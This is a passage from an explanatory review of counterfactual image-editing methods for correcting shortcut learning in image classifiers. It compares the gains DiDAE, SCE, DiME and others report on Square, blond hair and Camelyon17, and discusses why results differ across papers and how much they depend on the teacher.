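DiDAE clearly did best on blond hair. Its lead on Camelyon17 is less certain because its results varied so much and SCE had only one run. In that dataset the hospital matched the label in every training image, so the edits had to supply every combination of hospital and label that the training set lacked. DiDAE is also far faster. At the speeds measured on Square, 1,000 edits would take about 21 seconds with DiDAE and 14 hours with SCE.

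The study also reports that DiDAE with CFKD beat the methods that need shortcut labels. On Square its gain was 80.1%, compared with 56.2% for both P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, 20.8% for Group DRO and 2.0% for DFR. Three of the four figures for the competing methods can be calculated, to within rounding, from the accuracies in Delzer and Bender's table, and so can SCE's 23.4% on blond hair. The two papers therefore appear to share some runs, so their agreement on these figures isn't a replication.

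A less demanding correction is to delete the shortcut's direction from the features of the classifier's underlying network. For blond hair, this produced a gain of 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for CFKD on the same kind of classifier. Bender and colleagues explain that large networks store a concept in several overlapping directions, so deleting one leaves the others.

### One dataset, three sets of gains

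The Square figures for DiME and FastDiME are surprising to anyone who has read the study that introduced SCE. There, in 2025, Bender and colleagues reported a gain of 9.3% for DiME and −3.3% for FastDiME. A preliminary version of the DiDAE study, by Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, has a third set. The table shows the gain and, in brackets, the share of edits that flipped both the classifier and a distilled copy of it, all in percent:

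| Editing method | SCE study, 2025 | Preliminary DiDAE study, 2026 | DiDAE study, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 (3.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 38.8 (1.2) |
| DiME | 9.3 (9.1) | 0.0 (6.0) | 69.1 (8.0) |
| FastDiME | −3.3 (8.8) | 8.8 (6.5) | 66.3 (6.9) |
| SCE | 93.4 (96.1) | 88.8 (36.0) | 90.6 (92.1) |

The 2025 classifier started from weights already trained on other photographs, whereas the classifiers in both 2026 papers were trained from scratch. This difference in protocol can't explain the jump within 2026. The two DiDAE papers also describe the same type of classifier, the same 98% link between shortcut and label, a balanced test set of the same size and the same formula for gain.

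Chance probably doesn't explain DiME's gain, which varied by only 3.5 points across the four runs in October, but it may explain some of ACE's change. ACE's standard deviation was also 38.8, which is what two runs with no gain and two with a gain of about 78% would produce, so a paper with a single run could have reported a very different result.

The figures in brackets, which give the share of edits that carried over to the copy, are a better clue. For DiME and FastDiME, this share hardly changed between the three papers and was always below 10%. If the edits were about as good each time, the difference probably arose later, in the filtering, the teacher's decisions or the retraining. The October paper describes its filters and the number of edits in detail, but the preliminary version gives no such figures, so either could have changed.

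Bender and colleagues treat the gain from retraining as their most important measure of an editing method, arguing that an edit without visible meaning "teaches the student nothing". Yet in October, retraining on DiME's edits removed 69% of the errors, although only 8% of the edits carried over. Bender and colleagues suggest that a few good edits may be enough on simple data. If so, a high gain doesn't mean that most of a method's edits reveal the shortcut. Sadiku and colleagues' results on Waterbirds also suggest that edits too faint for people to interpret can improve a classifier.

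A helpful control would be to retrain the same classifier on unguided reconstructions of the same images, with their original labels, and subtract the resulting gain from the gain with edits. DAE's zero gain on Square can't serve as this control, because DAE never flipped a label there and so supplied no edits to train on.

Gains from different papers shouldn't be ranked together until someone explains the jump. SCE came first on Square all three times, so that result is fairly solid, but the order of the other three methods was different each time. On blond hair, first place went from SCE in the preliminary study to DiDAE in October, though DiDAE had changed in between and now reproduced the original images more exactly.

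### What depends on the teacher

The teacher supplies all the knowledge about what belongs to the class. A teacher who also associates blond hair with women might accept an edit that only makes a man look feminine, and CFKD would then discard the images it needs to retrain the classifier.

Random mistakes do less harm at first. Suppose a classifier is so biased that 900 of 1,000 edits are false counterfactuals, and the teacher judges 90% of each kind correctly. The developer adds 810 false counterfactuals with the right label and 10 true ones with the wrong label, an error rate of about 1%. If retraining works and only 100 of the next 1,000 edits are false, the developer adds 90 correctly labelled images and 90 wrongly labelled ones, an error rate of 50%. Further rounds can therefore undo some of the improvement, which is a reason to stop early in addition to the diminishing returns that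 Delzer and Bender mention.

Human teachers also have limited time. Four edits for each of 1,000 images, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments, would require 4,000 decisions from the teacher. DiDAE can reduce this number because each of its edits follows a known concept. A person can then judge a whole concept at once from a collage of examples. On Square, this worked as well as a separate decision for each edit, with gains of 80.1% and 79.2%. On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the concepts were less cleanly separated, so one decision accepted or rejected good and bad edits together.

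In both 2026 benchmarks the teacher was usually a network. The human teachers in the DiDAE study were its own authors, who knew what they were looking for. Bender and colleagues call gain "coarse and teacher-dependent" for this reason.

Bender is also a co-author of every CFKD result described here, including the original method and the study by Delzer and Bender, which they describe as a reproducibility study. Other groups have tested parts of the idea. Fathi and colleagues, for example, improved their chest X-ray classifier by adding edits that left the black dot alone. Their result supports retraining on edited images in general, but they used no teacher and didn't sort the edits into true and false, so it can't confirm the gains reported for CFKD. The Square data would be a good place for an outside group to start, since a short program can generate the images and their correct labels,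 and the published gains for DiME already differ by 69 points.
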